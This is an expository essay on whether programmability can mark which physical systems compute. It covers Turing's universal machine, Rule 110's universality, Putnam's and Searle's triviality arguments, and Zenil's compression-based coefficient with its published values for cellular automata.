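# Programmability as the criterion for physical computation

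## What a program is, and why it is hard to say what computes

Physical computation is the computing that concrete physical systems do, as opposed to the operations of an abstract machine. Laptops and pocket calculators are the standard cases. Many neuroscientists would add the brain, but hardly anyone would add a rock. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, observes that such cases are easy to sort but the sorting is hard to justify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a customer who bought an ordinary rock as a computer should probably get a refund. Yet philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on what the rock lacks.

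We can't identify which systems compute by asking which ones a computer can simulate. Programs simulate rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems, and few people think a storm calculates because a program can forecast it. An account of physical computation needs to explain how a system that carries out a computation differs from one that a computation only describes.

One proposal is that a physical system computes if, and to the degree that, someone can program it to behave in different ways. A laptop can lay out a letter or play chess, depending on the instructions its owner gives it, but no instructions will get a rock to do either. Whether the proposal works depends on what a program is, and the mathematics of computing does not define that as neatly as one might hope.

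### Machines, and machines that run machines

The usual starting point is the Turing machine, an abstract device that the English mathematician Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, and each square is blank or bears one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and has a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the scanned symbol together determine its next step. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. A table with a line for each combination of state and symbol describes the machine completely.

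Turing's first example is a machine with four states that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and goes into state 2. In state 2 it moves right and goes into state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and goes into state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. The moves without printing leave every second square blank, and Turing's more elaborate machines use these squares for rough notes.

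Turing then turned such tables into numbers. He used a fixed scheme to write each line as a string of letters, then replaced each letter with a digit. The first line of the example ("in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go into state 2") becomes 313325311, and the whole table becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover the table from the number.

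Since a tape can hold a number, a tape can hold a machine. Turing used this to design a universal machine. Given the description of any other machine on its tape, the universal machine looks up the line that applies, does what the line prescribes, and looks up the next. Turing reached the design by imagining a machine with its rules written inside itself, and then regarding the rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others". In the notation of Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, a machine U is universal if, for every machine M and input s,

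U(⟨M⟩, s) = M(s) whenever M halts on s,

and U runs on for ever whenever M does. Here ⟨M⟩ is the code for M. In the ordinary sense of the word, ⟨M⟩ is a program, and a device is programmable if it can take such codes and do the task that each one selects. A laptop comes close to being a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. Neither can compute everything. One can list all Turing machines one after another, but no list contains all the functions on the whole numbers, so most functions have no machine.

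The universal machine also makes it harder to distinguish a program from the data it works on. For example, given a machine that adds two numbers, one can build a second machine with extra states that write 7 and 5 on a blank tape before the adder's states run. This second machine takes no input and prints 12, because the data are now part of its construction. The same can be done for any machine and any fixed input. Conversely, the adder's whole table can be written on the tape of a universal machine, where it is data. Zenil concludes that there is no essential distinction between program and data, and makes the same claim about hardware and software in *What is Nature-like Computation?* (2012).

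Whether an input counts as data or as a program matters for any criterion built on programming. Someone who keys 7 and 5 into an adder may be supplying data or selecting one of the adder's many possible behaviours, and mathematically, neither description is better. Zenil's definition, on which a system computes if one can make it behave differently, accepts the second description and counts a pocket calculator as highly programmable. The input can also be built into the machine, giving one that simply prints 12, but this preserves a single run and loses what the adder would have done with other inputs, such as 8 and 6.

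### A computer that nobody designed

Turing's machines and laptops are designed, but universality also arises without design in a family of very simple systems. A designer's purpose therefore can't be used to tell which systems are computers.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every tick all the cells change together, and each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells with two colours each give eight possible neighbourhoods, and a rule must fix an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced them in 1983, numbered them by listing the eight outcomes in a standard order and reading the list as a binary number. For Rule 110 the list is this:

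| Left cell, cell itself, right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is binary for 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives an equivalent recipe that is easier to use by hand: a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Everything else stays as it was. Starting from one black cell on a white row, the first six steps are:

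```
step 0   □□□□□□■
step 1   □□□□□■■
step 2   □□□□■■■
step 3   □□□■■□■
step 4   □□■■■■■
step 5   □■■□□□■
step 6   ■■■□□■■
```

At step 3 there are three black cells in a row, and the middle one turns white because both its neighbours are black. At step 5 there are five, and the middle three turn white for the same reason. The pattern spreads to the left and soon becomes intricate, with localised structures that travel along the row and collide.

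Researchers already knew of universal cellular automata, but these had far more elaborate rules. One on the Wolfram Science site, built to be universal, has 19 colours and looks two cells away in each direction. Given a coded version of another automaton, Rule 30, it takes 848 steps to reproduce 16 steps of Rule 30, or 53 for each. By the late 1980s, the fewest colours in any known universal nearest-neighbour rule was seven, which still means 343 cases, compared with eight for Rule 110. Wolfram admits in *A New Kind of Science* that, from Rule 110's table alone, the idea that it is universal seems "at first quite absurd".

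In 1985 Wolfram suspected that the cellular automaton Rule 110 was universal, and he later asked a young assistant, Matthew Cook, to work on the problem. For a while Cook doubted that anyone would ever prove it. He found the main elements of a proof in 1994 and published the proof in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

Cook's proof first converts an arbitrary Turing machine into a tag system, a device that repeatedly deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds new ones at the back, choosing them by the first symbol deleted. It then converts the tag system into a simpler device called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of strings to append. At each step, the cyclic tag system removes the front symbol, appends the current list entry if that symbol was a Y, and moves to the next entry, returning to the first after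 the last. With the list "YN, N" and the starting string Y, the string becomes YN, then NN, then N, and finally the empty string.

The last translation turns the cyclic tag system into a starting row for Rule 110. A central stretch of cells encodes the string, a pattern to its right encodes the list over and over, and another repeating pattern to its left supplies structures that travel in to meet the data. As the eight-case rule updates the row, travelling structures collide, and the collisions carry out the deleting and appending. In Cook's 2009 version, an observer can look for the cell sequence 01101001101000, which eventually appears if and only if the original Turing machine halts.

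Rule 110 is therefore fully programmable, because with the right starting row it can simulate any Turing machine. Nobody designed it for that. Wolfram found it by going through all the simplest rules, which makes it plausible that other systems, including natural ones, are programmable without having been designed to be. However, the proof requires an infinite starting row, with repeating patterns on both sides, that someone has prepared by a long compilation. When Rule 110 starts from a single black cell on a white row, it does not run a program that anyone chose. Every system of this kind raises the question of how much of its computing ability is due to the preparation.

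### The mapping account and the rock

If design does not settle what computes, a natural alternative is to compare the physical system directly with the abstract machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this approach, called the mapping account, to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its states can be matched with the states of the abstract machine so that whenever the machine goes from one state to another, the system goes from a state matching the first to a state matching the second.

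Engineers already work in much this way. They let one range of voltages stand for 0 and another for 1, and they could have chosen differently. The physical transitions only have to match those of the computation, so logic gates need no electricity and could in principle consist of cats, mice and cheese, as the philosopher Ned Block pointed out.

The trouble is that matches are cheap. Consider a rock in the morning sun, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Now take a machine with two states that simply alternates between them, and call T and T+2 "0" and T+1 and T+3 "1". The rock has gone through 0, 1, 0, 1, exactly as the machine would. The same rock on the same morning will also serve for another machine, one that passes from A to B to C and then stays in C:

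| Rock's temperature | Label for the alternating machine | Label for the machine that stops |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | A |
| T+1 | 1 | B |
| T+2 | 0 | C |
| T+3 | 1 | C |

Both columns satisfy the mapping account. Nothing about the rock changed between them, and the labels did all the work.

Putnam turned this into a general argument in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers sets it out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. The argument at first covers only automata that take no input. It assumes that an ordinary physical object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because, according to Putnam, every such object is exposed to radiation from some natural clock. For example, a rock's history from 12:00 to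 12:07 can be divided into seven one-minute stages, s₁ to s₇. If the automaton's run is ABABABA, we can define a physical state *a* as "in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state *b* as "in s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then passes through *abababa*, which matches the run. Because the stages never repeat, we can group them to match any automaton's run. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, given the conditions around the rock, and concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton.

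The restriction to machines without input excludes less than it seems to, because the conversion that turned the adder into a machine printing 12 also works on a word processor. If every keystroke of an afternoon's work is fixed in advance, the word processor becomes a machine with no input and, since the afternoon ends, only finitely many states. If the argument is sound, the rock went through that run as well. Chalmers replies that a real implementation must also make the right transitions in cases that did not occur, and the rock's labels do not cover those cases.

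John Searle argued less formally for a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and again in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He claimed that, on the standard definition, any object is a digital computer under some description. The wall behind him, he said, was running Wordstar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program, and a big enough wall would be running every program. Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, reports that Jack Copeland later supplied one for objects with enough distinguishable parts. The proof assumes that the part of the wall counting as a given memory register may change from moment to moment. This assumption is very permissive, and Copeland himself took the result as a reason to reject such a loose notion of running a program.

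Arguments of this kind are called triviality arguments because they threaten to make it trivial to say that something computes. Shagrir illustrates the problem with factoring numbers into primes. Computer scientists work to find faster factoring methods and to build machines that run them. If every object runs every program, any rock already runs both the slow methods and the fast ones, and that work is pointless.

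Pancomputationalism is the view that everything computes. The unlimited version holds that every physical system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones. Putnam's and Searle's arguments lead to this version. The limited version holds only that every system performs some computation. Some people accept it because they identify computation with causal structure, which everything has, and some physicists accept it because they think the world is fundamentally computational. The limited version allows a laptop and a rock to perform different computations, but it still implies that the rock computes something.

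### What programmability promises

A criterion based on programming addresses the problem that the rock example shows. The labels in the table above were chosen after the rock had warmed up, and they fitted because whoever chose them knew what had happened. Nobody can give the rock a description of a third machine in advance and have it behave accordingly, but this is possible with a universal machine, and one can check its behaviour against one description after another.

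Searle mentioned "programmability and controllability" among the features that a more realistic definition of computation might stress. He thought such a definition could probably block the result that everything runs every program, but he did not think it would solve what he took to be the deeper problem, that 0s and 1s are labels assigned by an observer and not part of the physics.

The criterion still has considerable promise because applying it does not require knowing what a system's inner states represent or what a designer intended, so Rule 110 passes it just as a laptop does. It also separates systems that we can instruct from those that we cannot, and it allows for degrees, since some systems accept a far wider range of instructions than others.

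## Zenil's account: a system computes if it can be made to behave differently

Hector Zenil works mainly on algorithmic complexity, the study of the shortest program that can produce a given object. He first devised his measure of programmability to study how simple computer programs behave over time, then used it as the basis for an account of physical computation in two papers of 2012 and 2013. In the later paper he writes that "computing is about programming a system to behave in different ways". He is mainly concerned with natural systems. Some physicists and biologists now describe cells, molecules and even the universe as computing, and he wants a definition that people can use to check such descriptions.

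### Systems whose inner workings nobody knows

The usual way to show that one machine can do another's work is to write a translation between them. Let φ be a universal machine and ω any other computing process. In Zenil's notation there is then an encoding 𝓜 that turns every input x for ω into an input for φ, and decoding φ's result gives the answer that ω would have given:

𝓜⁻¹(φ(𝓜(x))) = ω(x) whenever ω halts on x.

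Cook's proof about Rule 110 is a chain of such translations. The mapping account applies the same idea to physical systems by matching their states with those of an abstract machine. In both cases, the translator must know the system's states and which of them marks the end of the calculation.

Engineers know these things about a laptop, but nobody knows them about most natural systems. Zenil quotes Michael Conrad, who wrote on the limits of programmable machines, as saying that we know next to nothing about the basic operations or symbols of real systems. Any condition of a river or a cell that we called its halting state would be an arbitrary choice, and we often can't tell how the system reached that state.

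Zenil, Schmidt and Tegnér (2015), in *Causality, Information and Biological Computation*, show how hard it is to identify a system's rule by observation, even in the easiest case. Rule 30, like Rule 110, is a list of only eight outcomes. An observer who can see the cells but not the rule must record all eight neighbourhoods, and the colour that follows each, without error. That takes at least eight observations at each of two consecutive moments. If the observer misses only the case of a black cell to the left of two white ones, Rule 14 fits the evidence as well as Rule 30 does. Yet starting from one black cell, Rule 14 produces a pair of black cells that moves left for ever, while Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random. The task is harder for a living cell, which has no eight-line rule and whose observers must also deal with noise.

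Zenil also argues from the theory of computing. No general method can tell from a machine's table whether the machine will ever halt, so in general one has to run it and wait. Similarly, no general method can tell whether a natural system will ever reach a certain configuration. He concludes that one has to give up defining natural computation through states and functions. Zenil takes a similar point about large programs from Richard De Millo and others. A program such as an air traffic controller is too complex for anyone to prove correct in practice, so engineers test it by experiment, much as they would test a physical object.

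The halting problem supports Zenil's argument less than he thinks. It rules out a single method that works for every machine, but it doesn't stop anyone from working out the states of a particular one. His practical point that we may not know a system's states is more persuasive, but it concerns the investigators' knowledge. A cell might have computational states that nobody has found. Getting from "we cannot apply this definition" to "we should define computing some other way" also requires the assumption that a definition of computing should be usable on the systems in question. Zenil accepts this assumption, since he calls his approach pragmatic and says that he wants "a metric that we can use". But he gives no reason to accept it that would apply to someone who wants to know what computing is, whether or not anybody can detect it.

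Those who do follow him can study a system without opening it, by giving it different inputs and recording whether it does different things. This requires no theory of the system's states and works for any material. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century, was to be entirely mechanical, so electricity can't be essential to computing. Zenil extends the point to every material and architecture. On his account, a computation needs some physical carrier, but only the carrier's behaviour matters.

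Zenil asks his readers to grant that digital computers compute. They are physical objects, made by rearranging ordinary matter, so at least some parts of nature can compute. He then asks how far any other object behaves like a digital computer. He thinks digital computers are distinctive because people can get them to do different things, so he defines computing by that ability. If a system gives the same output for every input, or returns every input unchanged, Zenil says it is not a computer. He allows many degrees of computing between these cases and a laptop.

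### Programming in the wide sense

In the ordinary sense, to program a machine is to give it instructions. Turing describes programming as constructing a table of instructions and putting it into the machine. One of his sample instructions is 6809430217. The last two digits specify the operation, which is to add the number stored at position 6809 to the number at position 4302 and leave the result at 4302.

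Zenil uses "programmable" more broadly. He calls a system programmable if someone can, "by any means", make it behave differently from the way it was already behaving. By this definition, pressing 7 × 8 on a pocket calculator programs it, because its output depends completely on the keys pressed. Most people would say that they use a calculator and do not program it, because nobody can give it a new kind of task. But Zenil sees no essential difference between altering a machine and feeding it an input.

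The wide sense lets Zenil answer the objection that programmability is too strict a requirement for computation. Many people would grant that some neural networks compute although nobody writes instructions for them. Zenil replies that this objection confuses the standard meaning of programming with his own, under which a network is programmable if it responds differently to different inputs. The wide sense also removes a familiar distinction, since a calculator and a laptop now differ only in degree. Zenil says he sees no essential reason to put them in different categories.

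Zenil also considered a definition closer to ordinary usage. The computer scientist Javier Blanco had suggested that a program is whatever turns a general-purpose computer into a special-purpose one. Zenil likes the idea but thinks it defines things in the wrong order, since one would have to define a universal machine before defining computation. Universality is the harder notion, and he fears that a definition built on it would equate computation with universal computation.

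Something that does nothing can't compute, even in the widest sense of "programmable". A written description of a mathematical function has no behaviour, so Zenil would not call it a computer. A person with a pencil, or a machine, has to carry the function out. He applies the same reasoning to the universe, so a mathematical structure that only describes the world would need something to carry it out before anyone could call it a computer.

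### Variability, control and universality

Zenil offers five definitions as first approaches. The simplest concerns variability. Suppose a system M is given each of a list of inputs U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, and everything it does is recorded. The variability of M is the number of different histories it can have, and Zenil is particularly interested in the greatest difference between any two of them. These quantities are separate, since a machine can have a thousand histories that differ only slightly or just two that differ greatly. His numerical coefficient, ℂ, doesn't exactly match either one, because it is based on average differences over many inputs.

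Zenil defines programmability as a system's ability to change its behaviour in response to external stimuli, which combines variability with external control. Zenil and colleagues show why both are necessary. The weather varies enormously, but hardly anyone can control it. A rock is easy to control, but it has almost no different behaviours to choose between. They imagine plotting variability against controllability, with programmable systems, including living organisms, along the diagonal.

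Random objects are especially hard to control. According to Zenil (2017), in *Paths to Unconventional Computing*, the only practical way to reprogram a random object is to change every bit of it. No short rule produces a sequence of a thousand random digits, for example, so there is no rule to adjust, and anyone who wants a different sequence has to supply each digit. In a system that follows a rule, a small change of input can change the result in a large and orderly way.

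Control is still the less developed half of the definition. Zenil sometimes writes of making a system behave differently and sometimes of making it behave "in a desired way", but these differ. Dropping a radio will probably make it behave differently, but getting it to play another station takes a knob that does the same thing each time. The verbal definition mentions control without specifying how reliable or how fine it must be, so it matters a lot whether the measure makes up for this.

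Zenil then defines computational universality as maximum programmability, whereas the usual approach is to prove a machine universal and conclude that it is fully programmable. He starts with the ability to respond to inputs and places universal machines at the top of the scale, which makes sense because a universal machine can do whatever any other machine does. This definition doesn't provide a test for universality, however. Every universal system must respond to its input, but Zenil acknowledges that a system can respond strongly without being universal.

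The remaining two definitions concern speed. A system is efficiently programmable if it reaches its greatest changes of behaviour in polynomial time of a small degree, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a low power, such as the square, of the size of the problem. Efficient universal computation is universality with measurable variations that appear within the same limit. Zenil wants to guard against Turing tarpits, systems that can in principle compute anything but are so awkward that hardly anyone could get them to do something useful. He wants to grade systems by how easily they can be programmed in practice, which a proof of universality doesn't establish.

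### A Turing test for computing

Zenil models his procedure on Turing's test of intelligence. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to answer, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator in one room has to work out from typewritten answers which of two people in another room is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. The interrogator can't see, touch or hear the players, because Turing saw no point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh.

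In the version for computing, the hidden player is any physical or abstract system. The questions are the system's inputs or starting conditions, and the answer is a record of what it does next. A lossless compression program, which shortens a file in a way that lets the original be recovered exactly, takes the interrogator's place. The more regular a file is, the more it shrinks, so a hundred 1s in a row shrink to almost nothing, while a hundred random digits hardly shrink at all. The compressed length is therefore a rough estimate of the record's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it.

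| | Turing's game | Zenil's test |
|---|---|---|
| Property in question | Thought | Programmability |
| Undisputed example | Human beings | Digital computers |
| Hidden player | A machine or a human being | Any system |
| Questions | Typed sentences | Inputs or starting conditions |
| Judge | A human interrogator | A compression program |
| Result | How often the judge goes wrong | How much the compressed lengths differ |

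A system does well if inputs with different amounts of information lead to outputs with different amounts of information. Zenil and colleagues describe two ways a system can fail: it can give the same trivial output for every input, or it can give only random-looking outputs, which all compress so badly that their compressed lengths are nearly the same, however different the outputs look.

In both tests the judge has only behaviour to go on, and this is the part of the analogy that Zenil cares about most. Both judges can also make mistakes. A compression program can miss a regularity, just as a human interrogator can miss a clue. For example, ordinary compression programs find no regularity in the digits of π, although a short program generates them. Either judge may do better with more time. A programmable system whose output looks like noise would also fool the compression program, much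 as a clever person can fool an interrogator by pretending to be stupid. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence than passing it.

The analogy with Turing's test is looser in other respects. Turing's interrogator compares a machine with a human being, but the new test does not compare the system with a computer. The compression program compares the system's answers with one another, so it detects whether the system responds to its inputs but does not directly check whether it responds as a computer would. Zenil avoids the word "imitation" because it suggests that a natural system might intend to copy something. He also wants a scale, whereas Turing's game is usually taken to give a yes-or-no verdict. In *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, Zenil (2014) writes that the purpose is to indicate whether one can actually program a thing to behave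 like a standard computer, and that the more tasks one can reprogram it to perform, the higher its computing value.

The greatest difference is that Turing's interrogator understands the answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. An interrogator who checks the addition learns something about the player, since people make slips of this kind. A compression program would compress the right and wrong answers to practically the same length. The new test measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are right. This suits natural systems, for which nobody has fixed a right answer, but it leaves out much of what Turing's interrogator could use to judge the player.

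Zenil considers the objection that his test has no true questioner. The compression program evaluates answers but never asks anything, so the test depends on something outside it, whereas Turing's interrogator does both jobs. He calls this a legitimate point and answers it with a construction from the theory of computing. Suppose S is the system and E is a list of inputs for it, possibly an infinite one. Some program p_E generates the list. One can then build a new system S′ that takes codes for both,

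S′(⟨S⟩, ⟨p_E⟩),

and behaves like S while feeding it one input from the list after another. The questions are now inside the system under test, so he thinks it makes no essential difference whether they arrive one at a time from outside or all at once.

The construction does show that a program can produce the questions without a live questioner. However, it uses ⟨S⟩, a complete code for the system. We have one for a cellular automaton, but Zenil said at the outset that we lack one for a living cell. In a laboratory, somebody still has to decide whether to vary the temperature, the light or the chemistry, and over what range. And if the list of questions is prepared in advance, the next question can't depend on the last answer, as it would with a good interrogator.

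### The dispute with Fodor

The test does not depend on what a system's states mean. That puts Zenil at odds with a tradition in the philosophy of mind called the semantic account, which Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation". On this account, a physical process is a computation only if it handles representations, that is, states that stand for something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the account is appealing because most people assume that minds and digital computers handle representations and that most other things do not, so it excludes nearly everything except minds and computers. Shagrir, who defends a version of it, holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, which stomachs and hurricanes lack.

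Zenil agrees with Fodor that the brain is a computer, but his reason is that one can program it. He says that one should neither accept nor reject the slogan. This neutrality is hard to reconcile with his claim that a natural process has a computational value if and only if one can program it, regardless of whether it represents anything. By that criterion, the slogan is false if even one programmable process represents nothing.

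Some processes do seem to compute without representing anything. Gualtiero Piccinini points out in *Does Computation Require Representation?* (The Brains Blog, 2015) that one can program a digital computer to put meaningless strings of letters into alphabetical order, and it would be very odd to say that the machine has stopped computing. Defenders of the semantic account can answer that the machine still represents letters, or positions in the alphabet, and the dispute is then over how little can count as a representation. Piccinini draws a different lesson from the example than Zenil would. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, computing depends on a mechanism having the function of processing its inputs by a rule, so one can give up representation without relying on behaviour alone.

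Zenil's example is the billiard-ball computer, a design that performs digital computation through the motion and collisions of balls. Philosophers who adopted the semantic account wanted to separate minds and computers from things like billiard balls, tables and rocks. On Zenil's account, this arrangement of billiard balls computes because its results vary with how one sets the balls moving. To reach the same conclusion, a defender of the semantic account would have to find something that the balls represent, most likely the numbers the designer had in mind.

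If meaning comes from designers and users, though, whether something computes depends on whether anybody is using it. Zenil objects to this in his reply to Searle, who holds that meaning is not intrinsic to physical symbols. We can program certain natural things, and on this view they would be computers while we used them and stop being computers when we lost interest, although nothing in them had changed. This is an objection to accounts on which users supply the meaning, but not to accounts on which a state represents something because it reliably correlates with it, since the correlation remains when nobody is using the system.

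Zenil concedes that his test needs a representation of another kind, because someone has to record a system's output and digitize it before the compression program can work on it. He compares this step to translating between programming languages in ordinary computing, and says that it requires no knowledge of the system's states. The concession doesn't prove Fodor right, because a film of a river represents the river to whoever watches it, but it doesn't follow that anything in the river represents anything.

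Representation gave Fodor's side a way of saying which computation a system performs, and programmability does not. If the states of a visual system stand for edges and distances, one can say that it computes distances from edges. Zenil accepts that his coefficient can't show on its own whether two computers compute the same function, and two systems may respond to their inputs at the same rate while doing unrelated things. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether brains should be classed with laptops or with rocks, but a psychologist who wants to explain how people judge distances needs to know which function the brain computes.

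## How the degree of programmability is measured

Zenil's coefficient ℂ measures how much a system's compressed records vary when its input changes, and whether that variation grows as the system runs for longer. A record is the whole history of a run, such as every row of a cellular automaton from the first step to the last. Zenil has to make several choices to reduce these records to a single number, and the number depends on those choices more than his papers suggest.

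### Complexity and compressed length

Suppose someone tosses a coin a hundred times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A hundred 1s in a row would astonish anybody, yet every other particular sequence is just as unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Probability therefore can't explain why one sequence looks random and another doesn't. Algorithmic complexity can. It also goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. For a string s and a fixed universal machine T, it is

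K(s) = min{ |p| : T(p) = s },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes T print s. As Zenil explains, a short loop prints the hundred 1s, and changing 100 to 1000 in the loop adds one digit to the program and 900 symbols to the output. For a sequence with no pattern, nobody can do better than a program that contains the sequence and prints it, which is slightly longer than the sequence itself.

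The choice of universal machine T matters little for long strings. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes K(s) by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every s. The translator can be longer than a short string.

No method can compute K for every string. Running every program shorter than s to see which ones print s fails because some of those programs run forever, and no general method identifies them. Compression gives an upper bound, because a compressed file together with the decompression program is itself a program that prints the original. A file that shrinks a lot must have low complexity, but a file that doesn't shrink may also have low complexity, as the digits of π do.

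Zenil's compressor was Mathematica's Compress function, which uses the same method as the gzip program. The method replaces a repeated stretch of data with a pointer to the earlier copy, then gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes. It compresses repetitive data well but misses most other kinds of order.

Compression only crudely approximates K, and ℂ works only because the approximation is crude. The record of Rule 30 over a thousand steps looks like noise, and the compressor hardly shrinks it. Yet its algorithmic complexity is tiny, since a short program can generate it from the eight-case rule, the starting row and the number of steps. The same is true of every record of every cellular automaton that starts from a small input. The true complexities of two such records can differ by little more than the number of bits needed to specify the inputs and the number of steps, which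 is negligible compared with a record of a million cells. With a perfect compressor, ℂ would therefore shrink to zero for every rule, including Rule 110.

One objection to the test is that two quite different processes might produce files that compress to the same length, and the test would then treat them as alike. Zenil replies that better compressors approach K, and that K will eventually separate any two processes that differ in complexity. But very different strings can have the same complexity, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of a hundred bits and only about a hundred possible values of K for them. Better compressors would also bring ℂ closer to zero. ℂ detects the regularity that an ordinary compressor can find. Zenil accepts part of this, since he describes ℂ as a family of measures, one for each compression program, and regards its dependence on the observer as an advantage.

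### From records to a slope

Zenil (2009), in *Compression-Based Investigation of the Dynamical Properties of Cellular Automata and Other Systems*, worked out the procedure on elementary cellular automata, before he used it to define computation. He begins by putting the inputs in order. If successive inputs were very unlike one another, a jump in the output might come from the inputs and not from the system. Zenil therefore uses the Gray code, a way of listing binary numbers in which each differs from the one before in a single digit. He adds a black cell at the right-hand end of each number, because the surrounding cells are white and a row ending in white would duplicate a shorter one. The list begins like this:

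```
input 0   □□□□■
input 1   □□□■■
input 2   □□■■■
input 3   □□■□■
input 4   □■■□■
input 5   □■■■■
input 6   □■□■■
input 7   □■□□■
input 8   ■■□□■
```

He then runs the automaton M for t steps on each of the first n inputs and compresses each record. Zenil writes C for the compressed length, but the letter L is easier to keep apart from ℂ. From the lengths he computes

c(n,t) = ( |L₁ − L₂| + |L₂ − L₃| + … + |Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ| ) / ( t(n − 1) ).

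The sum has n − 1 terms, so dividing by n − 1 gives the average change in compressed length from one input to the next. Zenil also divides by t, so that a system does not get a higher value merely because it ran longer. He repeats the calculation for longer and longer runs, which produces a sequence of values of c. He then fits a straight line to the sequence by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the values. The slope of this line is ℂ.

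The table below works through two imaginary systems, A and B, with four inputs each. All the lengths are invented.

| System | Steps t | Compressed lengths L₁ to L₄ | Sum of differences | c(4,t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40, 50, 45, 60 | 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 | 30/30 = 1.0 |
| A | 20 | 70, 110, 90, 150 | 40 + 20 + 60 = 120 | 120/60 = 2.0 |
| A | 30 | 100, 190, 145, 280 | 90 + 45 + 135 = 270 | 270/90 = 3.0 |
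| B | 10 | 100, 103, 101, 102 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6/30 = 0.2 |
| B | 20 | 390, 394, 391, 396 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 12/60 = 0.2 |
| B | 30 | 880, 886, 881, 888 | 6 + 5 + 7 = 18 | 18/90 = 0.2 |

For A, c rises by 1 with each row, so ℂ is 1. For B, c stays at 0.2, so ℂ is 0. B's records are much longer than A's, but they are all about the same length, and ℂ depends only on differences in length.

The value for A is 1 per extra block of ten steps, or 0.1 per step. If the lengths are in bytes, counting them in bits would make the value eight times as large. The units therefore affect the size of ℂ but not its sign. In the papers of 2012 and 2013, Zenil defines ℂ more generally as the rate of change over time of a curve f fitted to the values of c, ℂ = ∂f/∂t. He also warns that the result depends on n and t and is not guaranteed to converge as they grow.

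Because c compares each input with the next, the order of the inputs also matters, even in a complete list. Zenil argues that choosing the order could rig the result only for a finite time, since a complete list must eventually reach every input, but this is wrong for an average of successive differences. Suppose a system's records compress to 100 bytes for inputs of even length and to 200 for inputs of odd length. A list that alternates between even and odd lengths gives an average difference of 100 forever. A list that takes one even input, two odd, four even, eight odd and so on also reaches every input, but it switches so rarely that the average difference falls towards zero. The Gray code sets the order for rows of cells, but an experimenter studying a river or a living cell would have to choose one.

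### The published values

Before calculating any slopes, Zenil ran all 256 elementary rules from a single black cell and compressed the resulting patterns. Using only the compressed lengths, a clustering program set thirteen rules apart. Twelve of them are Rules 30, 45 and 110 and their equivalents with black and white or left and right swapped. Wolfram had classed these by eye as random-looking or complex. The thirteenth is Rule 73, which Zenil gives as an example of Wolfram's class of separate repeating patterns. This test ranks the rules by how complicated their patterns are from one starting row, but it doesn't measure how they respond to a change of input.

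For ℂ, Zenil found that 40 inputs and 200 steps were enough to distinguish the rules whose behaviour changes sharply with the input. He extended some calculations to 600 steps, in blocks of fifty. His table gives values for fourteen rules and puts two rules on the same line if they differ only by exchanging black and white or reversing left and right.

| Rule | ℂ | Equivalent among the fourteen | ℂ of the equivalent |
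|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.5 | 151 (colours exchanged) | 2.3 |
| 109 | 1.4 | 73 (colours exchanged) | 1.3 |
| 133 | 0.49 | none | |
| 183 | 0.30 | none | |
| 54 | 0.27 | 147 (colours exchanged) | 0.18 |
| 110 | 0.27 | none | |
| 97 | 0.22 | 41 (left and right reversed) | 0.21 |
| 45 | 0.026 | none | |
| 1 | −0.0028 | none | |
| 30 | −0.0030 | none | |

The next table gives the first ten values of c in the sequences that produced the highest and lowest of these coefficients. The last row gives the line fitted to each whole sequence, where x is the position in the sequence.

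| Position x | c for Rule 22 | c for Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.38 |
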